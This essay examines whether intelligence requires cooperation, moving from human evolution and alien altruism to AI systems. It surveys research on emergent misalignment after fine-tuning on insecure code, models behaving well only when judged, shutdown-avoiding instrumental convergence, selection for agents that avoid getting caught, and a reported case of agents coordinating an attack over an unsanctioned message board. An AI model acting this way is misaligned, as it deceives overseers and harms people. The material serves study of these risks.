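The calculation in which even odds stay even relies on premises 1 and 2, and doubts about them have different effects. If premise 1 is false and our ancestors became intelligent in some other way, the cultural route no longer explains why humans are prosocial, so H1 becomes more likely. If premise 2 is false and a species could build advanced technology through culture without cooperating, both H1 and H2 are false, and only H3 is left. So evidence against premise 2 doesn't support the view that intelligence and kindness go together.

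A more technical objection is that we kept the odds even by assuming, as background, that the observed minds came by the cultural route. We could instead treat the route as something we discovered about ourselves, and ask how likely each hypothesis made it. Carter thinks there is no absolute distinction between background conditions and evidence, as long as we take every relevant fact into account somewhere. Kotzen, in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, agrees that we should use all our evidence, including how we collected it, but notes that philosophers disagree about how to do this. He rejects one natural method, and argues that observer bias fails as a well-known reply in the debate over why the universe seems suited to life.

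How much our being cooperators favors H1 over H2 can depend on the sampling assumption and the reference group. Suppose the two hypotheses start at even odds and imply the same number of cooperative observers, but H2 also implies one loner for every four cooperators. A random technological observer is then certain to be a cooperator on H1 and 80% likely to be one on H2. On the self-sampling assumption, finding that we are cooperators raises the probability of H1 to 0.56 if the reference group is all technological observers, but leaves the odds even if the group is only observers who came by the cultural route. On the self-indication assumption, the extra loners first raise the odds of H2 by a factor of 1.25, and finding that we are cooperators cancels this, so the odds stay even. The evidence therefore favors H1 in only one of the three cases, and only slightly unless loners are very common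 on H2.

Earth has no uncooperative technological species, but this is weak evidence that none could have evolved, and so weak support for H1. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the first species to reach human-level intelligence may prevent others from doing so. Humans have caused mass extinctions, and no other hominins survive. The first technological species would probably find itself alone, whichever route produced it.

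The argument removes a reason to believe H1 but gives no reason to reject it. Someone who already thought H1 was 90% likely for other reasons should still think so. The argument should only lower the confidence of people who believed H1 because humans are both clever and cooperative.

The selection effect also doesn't prevent anyone from establishing H1 in another way. A researcher could try to show that any mind needs partners to develop advanced technology, perhaps because no single mind can hold enough knowledge or test enough ideas. If the reason applied to minds in general, we wouldn't need a sample of them. The best existing argument of this kind is that advanced technology requires specialists. But specialists can trade for selfish reasons, so the argument supports H1 only for the weaker kinds of prosociality. It also depends on limits of human memory and lifespan that other minds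 may not share.

### Cooperative aliens

The same reasoning applies to extraterrestrials. Several essays in Vakoch's collection *Extraterrestrial Altruism* (2014) consider how far Kershenbaum's expectation of cooperation on other worlds is justified. Albert Harrison's introductory chapter describes Jerome Barkow's argument that any species with technology we could recognise must be social, because its members would have to cooperate and pool their knowledge. This argument applies premises 1 and 2 to other planets.

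In the foreword, the astronomer Frank Drake warns against drawing conclusions about anything complicated from "a sample of one". He still finds it encouraging that altruism is so common among Earth's animals, because this suggests that altruism helps species survive and might evolve elsewhere. But his most detailed examples are penguins sheltering their young and birds defending their chicks. Parental care is probably widespread wherever offspring need it, but it gives a species no reason to help anyone else.

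Barkow's claim is weaker than H1 because it concerns only species that evolved. If evolution can reach technology only through culture, every alien civilisation might be cooperative even if H1 is false. So even if a thousand civilisations told us they cooperate, we wouldn't know whether an engineered mind would. We would learn more by asking how they became intelligent, since a cooperative species that had reached technology without culture would be evidence for H1.

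We might also be more likely to hear from generous civilisations. Drake notes that Earth is becoming harder to detect as cable and satellites replace million-watt television transmitters. A television satellite uses about 40 watts and sends almost none of it into deep space. If other civilisations have gone quiet in the same way, we may only be able to detect those that spend resources on a deliberate beacon. Drake therefore thinks altruism could be crucial to the search. The first civilisation we heard from would then be unrepresentative, because indifferent ones would stay silent. A beacon wouldn't prove good intentions, though. Mark Langston suggests in the same book that a warm greeting could come with instructions that would destroy anyone who followed them.

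Harrison proposes another filter. A civilisation we can detect is likely to be much older than ours, so it has probably survived the invention of weapons that could have destroyed it. He thinks peaceful and democratic societies are more likely to manage this. He cites figures showing that two democracies contained about 4% of the world's people in 1840, while democracies contained 57% by 2000, and he says democracies hardly ever fight one another. This is reasonable evidence about human states, but it comes from one species over 160 years. Harrison also says democracies will fight states that don't share their principles. A civilisation could last a long time by keeping the peace among its members and treating outsiders ruthlessly.

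Even if the members of every technological species cooperate with one another, the usual reasons for cooperation don't extend to us. Abhik Gupta, another contributor, points out that we aren't related to extraterrestrials and that distance would make it hard to exchange favours. If a civilisation were 100 light years away, each side would wait 200 years for a reply. In laboratory games, people learn to cooperate over many rounds, sometimes hundreds. Harrison compares brief contacts to the dealings of nineteenth-century pedlars, who could sell fake nutmegs carved from wood because they didn't expect to see their customers again. In Tomasello and colleagues' terms, a distant civilisation has no stake in our survival, so it would never benefit from helping us. It might talk to us out of curiosity, but it would probably already know most of what we could tell it.

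Aliens might also have reasons to be hostile. Barkow suggests that a species may have competed with another intelligent species during its evolution and become distrustful as a result. He thinks that if we contact anyone, we should present ourselves as generous collaborators and avoid sending pictures of ourselves or descriptions of our political beliefs, which could provoke a xenophobic reaction. Douglas Raybeck adds that predation is one path to intelligence, because predators have to find and trap their prey. Predators can still cooperate, as wolves do when they hunt in packs.

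Other contributors are more hopeful. Gupta observes that people care about animals, forests and rivers, none of which are their kin. Harrison mentions that diners leave tips at restaurants they will never visit again. Rolston (2014) suggests in *Terrestrial and extraterrestrial altruism* that the Golden Rule, treating others as you would want them to treat you, may be as universally true as the theory of relativity. But most humans who accept the rule also eat animals, and another species could accept it and still disagree with us about who counts as "others".

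## Whether the link to cooperation carries over to engineered systems

Engineered systems are the only minds we can study that didn't evolve, so only they could correct the route bias. Premise 5 does not establish how likely they are to be cooperative. That depends partly on whether the pressures that linked cooperation to knowledge in our ancestors also act on machines.

The most relevant machines are large language models, the programs behind chatbots. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers make them. Developers gather a huge amount of human writing and break it into words. The model estimates which word is likely to come next, and training adjusts it to reduce its errors. People then rate the model's answers, and developers adjust it again to give more of the answers people liked. Developers can also let a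 model attempt tasks and reinforce whatever works.

### The pressures on a child and on a model

Human children depend on other people for food for many years, and Hrdy thinks this favoured babies who noticed what pleased their carers. A model also needs a lot of chips, electricity and money before it becomes useful. But next-word prediction rewards only accurate guesses, so being pleasant gives a model no advantage at this stage.

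On the cultural route to intelligence, experts could refuse learners access to what they knew. Someone who wanted to make arrows in Tierra del Fuego had to stay on tolerable terms with a person who knew how. The people who wrote a model's training text don't get to vet the model first, and many of them are dead. Writers and publishers can still object. Farrell and colleagues describe an old conflict between people who produce information and distributors, who profit by getting it cheaply. But that conflict is between writers and companies, and a model's kindness wouldn't lead a publisher to drop its objection.

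Repeated dealings give even selfish partners a reason to cooperate. Roughly, helping benefits the helper when wB > C, where w is the chance of meeting again, B is the value of the returned favour and C is what the helper gives up. If B is 3 and C is 1, w must be above one in three. During training on next-word prediction, a model has no partner who could return or withhold a favour. Later it may exchange many messages with the same person, but this doesn't necessarily change the model. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, an essay by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, gives the example of explaining something new to GPT-4 and then opening a new chat, where the model no longer has that information.

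Reputation comes closest to having an equivalent in engineered systems. People talk about which chatbots lie or give bad advice, and customers can leave. But the company loses the money, and the model changes only if the company decides to retrain or replace it. Reputation therefore works through the developers' judgement, which may be better or worse than that of a band of hunter-gatherers.

Kinship wouldn't lead AI systems to cooperate with humans either. Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that we are more closely related to cows than to AI systems. If selection acted on AI systems as it does on genes, two copies of the same model would be like identical twins. They would have reason to help each other whenever the benefit to one exceeded the sacrifice by the other, but no such reason to help us.

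So training a language model reproduces hardly any of the pressures on the human learner. It depends on human cooperation, because people had to write clear explanations, but they were cooperating with human readers. Human learners grew up to teach, so a lineage of unhelpful learners would eventually have run out of teachers. A model can use the written record without ever having to contribute to it.

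### Whether text carries the norms of its writers

A model that imitates cooperative people's writing may still pick up their norms along with their facts. Brinkmann et al. (2023) argue in *Machine Culture* that intelligent machines now affect all three processes of cultural evolution (how new ideas arise, how they spread and which ones survive). They describe chatbots as a new mode of transmission in which the machine serves as a cultural model, something that people copy. A chatbot must acquire human culture before it can pass it on, and its training text mixes technical knowledge with manners and morals.

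Farrell and colleagues compare large models to print, markets and bureaucracies, which also let people use information that others have gathered. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is in effect drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi add that a model creates social relations between its users and the people who wrote its training text, though users have the illusion of dealing only with a machine. If this is right, much of a chatbot's apparent helpfulness is the helpfulness of those writers.

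But imitation can pass on bad behaviour as well as good. The Vancouver children copied an unfair division of stickers about as readily as a fair one, and human writing includes propaganda, threats and instructions for fraud. A model has to predict what liars say in novels and court records as well as what honest people say. This requires some grasp of what honesty is, but it doesn't commit the model to being honest. Even a perfect copy of human norms would include our habit of favouring our own group.

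Farrell and colleagues also note that models are most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. We should therefore expect inherited norms to work best in everyday exchanges, such as answering a polite question, and to be less dependable in situations that people have rarely or never faced, such as controlling a power grid while running as thousands of copies.

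Farrell and colleagues might say that asking whether a model is cooperative makes no more sense than asking whether a library catalogue is kind or selfish. They think large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents. If they are right, today's models aren't the mind-like systems that premise 5 concerns. But their description fits models that only predict text better than it fits models that developers have also trained, by trial and error, to carry out tasks. Even a system without motives can behave uncooperatively, just as simple programs can behave generously in repeated games.

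The more a system learns by trial and error, the less it needs to take from human writing, and what it learns this way doesn't bring human social norms with it. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) discusses Move 37, a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would play it at 1 in 10,000, and the move came from games the program had played against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, took only days to surpass what people had learned about the game over centuries.

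People can also take up such knowledge. The German science news service idw describes a 2026 experiment in which people learned either from one another or indirectly from AI systems that had found a highly successful strategy. In most of the groups that involved AI, the strategy lasted for several generations of learners. A contributor can therefore improve a human tradition without goodwill, though in this case people preserved the improvement.

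### Developers as breeders

Developers want helpful products, and this creates a new pressure toward cooperation. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich compare it to domestication. Breeders made many kinds of dog gentle and obedient, partly by killing the aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Developers likewise decide which AI systems to build, copy and withdraw, and they have reasons to remove deceitful ones. This resembles Hare and Wrangham's account of how our ancestors became less aggressive, except that people are now selecting machines instead of each other.

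A cooperative AI system of this kind wouldn't be evidence that intelligence requires cooperation, because its behavior would depend on what its breeders wanted. Boudry and Friederich note that some people breed dogs to fight, and that an army could select AI systems for being good at killing. Such systems would count as domesticated because humans controlled their reproduction, but they wouldn't be safe.

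Even well-meaning developers can select for the wrong thing, because raters reward answers that look good to them. An answer that flatters the rater or hides a mistake may score better than an honest one. More worryingly, a system might work out how people are judging it and behave well only to pass. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would have to be selfish already, so this doesn't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a reasonable objection to the claim that selection gradually creates selfishness, but it is less reassuring about safety, since a system could acquire an unwanted goal in some other way, including by accident.

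### Partners and moral reasoning

AI systems might also cooperate because they need one another, or need us. An agent that lacks a skill can trade for it, and Bostrom's argument that trustworthiness is useful also applies to machines. Hendrycks accepts this but thinks it protects humans only temporarily. People rarely cooperate with ravens, because ravens have little to offer them. If AI systems became far more capable than people, they might keep trading with each other but not with us.

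In Tomasello and colleagues' terms, engineered systems' stake in people would shrink as the systems learned to do people's jobs. It could shrink slowly if people kept control of things the systems needed, such as electricity or chip factories. Cooperation would then depend on who controlled those things, not on anyone's intelligence.

Another hope is that clever systems will reason their way to kindness. This would be a way of defending H1, the claim that technological intelligence always requires prosociality, without relying on the human example. Hendrycks says it needs three assumptions:

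- Moral claims can be true, and reason can discover which ones are.
- The true ones are good for humans if AI systems apply them.
- AI systems that know what is moral will act on it.

If we gave the first claim a 70% chance, and each of the others a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be about 34%. The second claim is less obvious than it sounds, because a system that wanted to maximise total pleasure might conclude that humans use too much space and energy, and replace them with happier machines.

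### Whether the drive to dominate is also left behind

The reasoning behind premise 5 also applies to less pleasant traits, such as competing for status, which may also come from our history. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Zador and the AI researcher LeCun argue that people expect machines to seize power because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain status and have offspring, but it is only a means to an end. AI systems never had to survive natural selection, so Zador and LeCun see no reason for them to have a survival instinct.

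The link between intelligence and cooperation is loose even among animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Female orang-utans don't seek dominance either, though males sometimes fight over females. These examples are few, but males and females of the same species presumably don't differ enough in intelligence to explain such different behaviour. If elephants had built computers, they might have associated intelligence with cooperation. The same selection effect shapes our fears about intelligent machines.

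Anyone who uses premise 5 to argue that machines may lack our kindness should therefore accept that they may also lack our ambition. Zador and LeCun go further and claim that a sentient AI wouldn't want to take over the world, but their argument supports only the claim that it need not want to. They also say that intelligence can serve whatever goals we set, which assumes that we can set goals accurately. Bostrom warns that the orthogonality thesis doesn't make this easy.

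The main counterargument is instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Suppose a machine could bring about any of ten outcomes, nine of which require it to keep running. If we pick its goal at random from the ten, there is a 90% chance that it will have a reason to avoid being switched off. Money, computing power and control over other agents are also useful for most goals because they widen the range of outcomes the machine can bring about.

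The argument is weakest where it assumes goals are chosen at random, because developers don't choose them that way. A system with a modest goal, or one that values obeying a request to stop, wouldn't fit the pattern. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, calls the whole argument weak and speculative, and says elsewhere that it relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. The argument does seem to require a system that plans ahead and cares about outcomes, but for such a system it gives a reason to seek power that has nothing to do with primate history.

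A system that didn't evolve can lack the instincts for both kindness and domination. Planning could still lead it to seek power as a means to other ends. It could also lead it to cooperate, but the system would have a reason to do so only while its partners were useful or able to retaliate. Concern for others' welfare isn't a means to anything, so planning alone wouldn't bring it back.

### Competition among AI systems

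Hendrycks disputes Zador and LeCun's starting point, because he thinks AI systems will be subject to natural selection. Selection requires only that individuals differ, that their successors resemble them, and that some spread more than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, since there are many of them, developers copy features from successful ones, and companies drop those that lose money.

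He gives the example of two business agents, one with the rule "never break the law" and the other with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second has more options and will sometimes make more money. If agents like it start as 1% of the total and spread 2% faster per generation, they would be about 7% after 100 generations and more than 99% after 500. AI generations could be very short, so this might not take long.

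The result depends on who does the selecting. If inspectors caught and withdrew 3% of the rule-breakers in each generation, the rule-breakers would decline, because 1.02 × 0.97 is less than 1. Boudry and Friederich make this objection more generally. They accept that AI development meets the three conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, and it has produced very unselfish animals. Blind natural selection favours selfishness because nobody is selecting for other traits.

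They also think AI development resembles ordinary evolution less than Hendrycks suggests. Engineers can predict the effects of some changes, borrow ideas from competitors and redesign systems from scratch, whereas natural selection mostly works with small changes passed from parent to offspring. AI systems that improved themselves might also plan their own development, which wouldn't be blind selection, though it wouldn't make them friendly.

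Both sides agree that if AI systems copied themselves and competed for computing power without human supervision, selection would probably favour the selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral". In his Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry describes a paper in which the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels make a similar distinction between breeder scenarios and ecosystem scenarios. They warn that evolving AI could become dangerous well before it reached human-level intelligence. Boudry agrees about the danger but thinks it is further off. The warning seems sensible, since viruses do a lot of damage without being clever.

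### Culture or brainpower

How much machines will need partners depends partly on why humans succeeded. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to leap ahead suddenly, debated Paul Christiano, who expects fast but more continuous progress. Humans are the usual example of such a leap, since our brains are similar to those of other apes, yet only we have walked on the Moon. If better individual brains caused this, a somewhat better AI system might surpass us as abruptly, but if culture did, the leap may have been a one-time event.

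Quintin Pope defended a version of the cultural explanation in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities that its safety measures don't keep up with. Pope argued that animals learn an enormous amount during their lives and lose nearly all of it when they die. Once our ancestors could pass on a good deal of knowledge, progress sped up dramatically because so much had been lost before. Developers don't delete everything each generation of models has learned, so Pope thought AI had no similar gain to make.

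In a reply to Pope, Kulveit notes that animals already had ways to pass on information without genes, including imitation, chemical signals and structures such as beaver dams. About 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action. He infers that monkeys could have copied much more than they do if copying had been worthwhile, so something other than the ability to copy must have changed. He suggests that culture may have been a new kind of search, running across many brains, that began when a particular idea or a language appeared. Such a search could begin suddenly, and we don't know enough to rule out something similar in AI.

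The neurons he cites are weak evidence about copying, given how poorly cebus monkeys and some chimpanzees learn by watching. But the take-off in Muthukrishna and colleagues' simulations supports his more cautious conclusion. The take-off needed several conditions at once, so we can't tell from a sudden change which one had been missing. Kulveit also warns against inferring the cause from what humans are like now. Chihuahuas are more docile than wolves, but not because their wolf ancestors were unusually docile.

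*Limits to Learning* applies the strongest form of the cultural view to machines, arguing that individual intelligence counts for little without data, and that data comes from many agents trying things and mostly failing. AlphaGo Zero could teach itself because people had invented a game that a computer can simulate perfectly. A lone AI system couldn't learn to take over the world this way, because it would have to learn from real failures that people would notice. If so, AI systems would need many partners to make progress, as humans did, and would have a selfish reason to get along with them. The danger would then come less from a single rogue system than from a society of machines with bad customs.

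If individual brainpower explains human success, by contrast, a sufficiently capable system might invent advanced technology alone. It would not need partners, so any kindness would have to come from its training.

A machine might accumulate knowledge the way a culture does, but without depending on others. People need one another partly because they forget, age and die, and can't copy what they know into someone else's mind. A system that didn't age could keep its own discoveries, and a thousand copies of it could each try something different and share the results. The copies might still need to coordinate, but none would have to persuade a stranger to teach it. Human culture depended on tolerance and teaching because knowledge had to pass between individuals with different interests, which copies of a single system might not have.

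## Cooperation and capability measured in AI systems

If technological intelligence always requires prosociality (H1), then the most capable AI systems should be at least somewhat cooperative. Researchers have tested many language models for cooperation, but all of these models learned from human text, so none developed independently of human culture. Their cooperation is therefore little evidence about intelligence in general, since it may come from that text or from their developers.

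An uncooperative model is somewhat more informative than a cooperative one, since it shows that a model can acquire human knowledge without human norms. But it may also have learned selfish play from people, because game theory textbooks explain why a player should betray a partner.

### Models that reason before they answer

Most early chatbots answered immediately, while reasoning models first write out intermediate steps, which makes them better at mathematics and planning. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared the two kinds of model in six economic games, with 100 trials per model in each game.

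In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players start with 100 points each. A player can keep the points or give them to the partner, who receives double. If both give, each has 200, and if both keep, each has 100. If one keeps while the other gives, the one who keeps has 300 and the other has nothing. In a single game, keeping therefore earns more than giving, whatever the partner does. In the public goods game, four players can each contribute 100 points to a pot that is doubled and split equally, so a player gets back only 50 points from their own contribution.

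These are the numbers of trials, out of 100, in which each model cooperated:

| Models (answers at once / reasons first) | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 (OpenAI) | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking (Google) | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking (Anthropic) | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

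The reasoning version cooperated less in all eight comparisons. The drop was very large for OpenAI's and Google's models but small for Anthropic's, and DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated even without reasoning. So the developer seems to matter at least as much as whether the model reasons.

GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason in steps before playing the public goods game. With 15 steps, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect. These results are better evidence than the comparison between models that reasoning reduced cooperation. However, GPT-4o wrote its own steps, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest". The extra steps may have changed the question from what to do to how to earn the most points.

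In ten-round public goods games, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four players using o1, a reasoning model, earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions. GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, while o1 contributed somewhat more. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at 57.5% and ended below 50%.

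Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in a longer game with seven players and 15 rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round and chose between two groups, one of which let its members reward or punish each other. Models that answered without reasoning first contributed between 13.7 tokens (GPT-4o) and 18.7 (Llama-3.3-70B) on average. The reasoning models contributed between 5.4 (o1-mini) and 12.6 (o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting). People in the experiment that inspired the study had contributed 18.3.

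However, o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer, giving 9.3 tokens on the low setting, 11.1 on medium and 12.6 on high. This doesn't fit the idea that more reasoning always makes a model more selfish. The high setting also made its behaviour more extreme. About two-thirds of its contributions were large, and nearly a third were close to nothing.

### Later models and larger tests

The largest later study points to the developer as the main influence on cooperation. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models were similar at coordinating with a partner and thinking several moves ahead, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, people cooperate about 37% of the time in single games of the prisoner's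 dilemma.

The developer explained more of this variation than the model's size, its generation or whether it reasoned. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time and its reasoning version 26.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39% of the time with or without reasoning first, and the two rates were within one percentage point of each other. This contradicts a simple reading of Li and Shirado's result, though the games and models were different.

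Cooperation also didn't move in one direction as models improved. Among OpenAI's smaller models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. If greater capability increased or reduced cooperation, we would expect both companies' models to have changed in the same direction.

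The comparison between large and small models isn't quite fair. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played against each other and against simple programs, while the nine most advanced models played only against the programs, with a single trial for each game and opponent. But the difference in opponents can't explain the gap between the two extremes. After a partner had just cooperated, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time. Opus did not cooperate unconditionally, since it did so only 4.5% of the time after a partner had betrayed it.

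Another 2026 study, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told players in a prisoner's dilemma how similar they were to each other. Raising the reasoning level of Gemini models from none to high made little difference to the overall pattern of cooperation, and mainly made the models switch more sharply between cooperating and defecting. Cooperation that looks like loyalty to one's own kind may come from calculation, because a player that expects a similar partner to make the same choice has a selfish reason to cooperate: mutual cooperation leaves both players better off than mutual defection.

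### What a move in a game can tell us

Affonso's ten-round games show how hard it is to infer goals from behaviour. The players knew which round was the last, so nobody could punish a betrayal in it. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round, stayed above 54% through the ninth, and never cooperated in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth, compared with 10–20% for people. Someone who saw only the first nine rounds might have thought that both models valued cooperation for its own sake.

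Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may not reason backwards from the end of the game. Developers might also have rewarded answers that sound fair without producing any concern for the partner. The games measure conduct and not what the orthogonality thesis calls final goals. Only a change in incentives, such as a last round, can distinguish between some of the possible goals, and many would still remain.

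*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that changing the scale of the payoffs changed how often models cooperated, even though the best strategy stayed the same. The effect varied with the model and the language of the instructions. Cooperation in the similarity experiments was robust to a different change in the payoffs, so the sensitivity isn't universal. Still, a cooperation rate from one game with one set of payoffs is a poor measure of a model's character.

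### When helping costs nothing

Another drawback of economic games as tests of goodwill is that the selfish choice is also the one that someone skilled in game theory would pick. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) avoided this problem in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* They put ten copies of the same model in a simulated workplace for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents could request and send pieces for free, and a sender kept its own copy. Their instructions were to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

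This is close to information sharing, the kind of prosociality the cultural route seems to need most. A simple program that asked for everything it needed and answered every request completed 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, Claude Sonnet 4 65%, o3-mini 50%, and the more capable o3 only 17%. Across eight models, the correlation between general capability and performance was 0.16. With so few models, a correlation would have to be about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

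A low score could mean that a model was unwilling to help or that it was bad at the job. To separate the two, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. These are the scores as percentages of the program's total:

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated (tests willingness to send) | Replies automated (tests skill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
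| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |

When other agents' replies came automatically, o3 did nearly everything right, but it didn't send enough information to others. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent information readily but was poor at asking for what it needed and finishing tasks. The more skilled model was therefore the less helpful one, even though nobody had anything to gain by being unhelpful.

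The result for o3-mini is harder to explain. It answered 95% of requests when nothing was automated, yet its score fell from 50% to 17% when the system made all the requests for it. The automatic requests may have confused it or changed how it behaved, in which case the test doesn't measure willingness alone. A small bonus for sending information improved the performance of models that had been withholding it, which suggests that withholding came more from indifference to anything that didn't affect an agent's own score than from hostility.

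### Retraining that changes conduct

Researchers can also separate ability from conduct by changing one and seeing what happens to the other. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) to write code with security flaws. The model then gave alarming answers to unrelated questions, such as saying it was willing to harm people or wanted to take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

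Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, to control for the effects of fine-tuning in general. The models then completed 240 sentences on subjects such as deception, power and violence. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

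GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only 2 of the 12 open models did so reliably, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both of which are very large. Across the 13 models, larger ones tended to change more, with a correlation of 0.67. That correlation depends mostly on a few models with over 200 billion parameters, and size is only a rough guide to capability. Models that were better behaved to begin with also deteriorated more.

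How much ability the models kept is less clear than people sometimes suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the models during training and found that the last well-behaved copy had, on average, already learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code. The models therefore usually learned the skill before they began to misbehave. But the figure covers one narrow skill in models that were not yet misaligned, so it doesn't measure how much general ability a misaligned model keeps. For GPT-4o, slower training preserved 97.7% of the narrow skill and removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

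Misaligned models could still write fluent and relevant answers, so they had clearly not collapsed. But Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the usual tests can confuse misalignment with lost ability. In their tests of eight models and 13 training datasets, models with similar overall scores misbehaved in very different ways.

The effect also depends on what the examples teach. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models they tested became misaligned, and stopping training early no longer prevented the misalignment without losing much of the skill. This is less surprising than the result with code, because a model that learns to endanger patients has already learned to disregard people's safety. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026),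 training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found that it was very sensitive to superficial features of the training examples. Earlier work had suggested that a little more training quickly realigns a misaligned model, but this recovery mostly disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length. On the other hand, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless examples, appeared aligned in standard tests but gave misaligned answers when the instructions concerned coding.

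If the effect is real in the largest models, brief training can turn a considerate model into a hostile one without destroying its fluency or its skill at the task. That is evidence against a strong link between capability and good conduct in these systems. The hostile answers resemble those of villains in human stories, so the effect doesn't show what a model would be like if it had never learned from people.

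### Strategies passed to successors

The experiments so far tested models at a single moment, whereas the cultural route ran over many generations. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, simulated such a process on a small scale. Each agent starts with 10 units of a resource. In every round, agents meet in pairs. One decides how much to give up, and the other receives twice that amount. Donors get information about the recipient's past conduct, so an agent can gain a reputation for generosity. Each agent is instructed to finish with as many units as possible and told that the best-performing half will survive.

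The survivors then pass advice to new agents, which write their own strategies. After ten generations, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become more cooperative and earned more. Agents based on Gemini 1.5 hadn't reliably improved, and those based on GPT-4o had become less cooperative. The rules were the same for all three, so selection for high scores didn't determine whether generosity would spread.

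GPT-4o's decline contrasts with its cooperation in 95 of Li and Shirado's 100 prisoner's dilemmas. Their instructions didn't tell it to earn as much as possible, and their experiment had no generations through which greedy advice could spread. A model that is generous in a single encounter may therefore belong to a population that becomes less generous over time.

Vallinder and Hughes couldn't tell whether selection had caused the changes, because new agents might tend to write more generous or meaner strategies whatever advice they receive. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a design that addresses this by adding a condition without selection. The agents in this design also don't know the rules of their market, so they can't plan around them.

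A cooperative population may still harm outsiders, as the fighters did in Choi and Bowles's simulation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on another company, Hugging Face, over several days.

### Knowledge beyond a single agent's reach

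*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) is the most direct test of whether language models can accumulate knowledge. Zhuang put several small models, each with one to four billion parameters, through repeated rounds of problem-solving. In each round, the models solved problems separately and checked one another's answers. A solution entered a shared memory only if every other model accepted it, and the models later trained on the best of these solutions. The next round began from what they had learned.

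On four tests, mostly of mathematics, the models' average scores rose by 8.8–18.9 percentage points over their starting level. Part of that gain didn't need a group. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, went from 37.0% to 55.9% in the group, but the best method for training it without the group achieved about two-thirds of that gain, reaching 49.4%.

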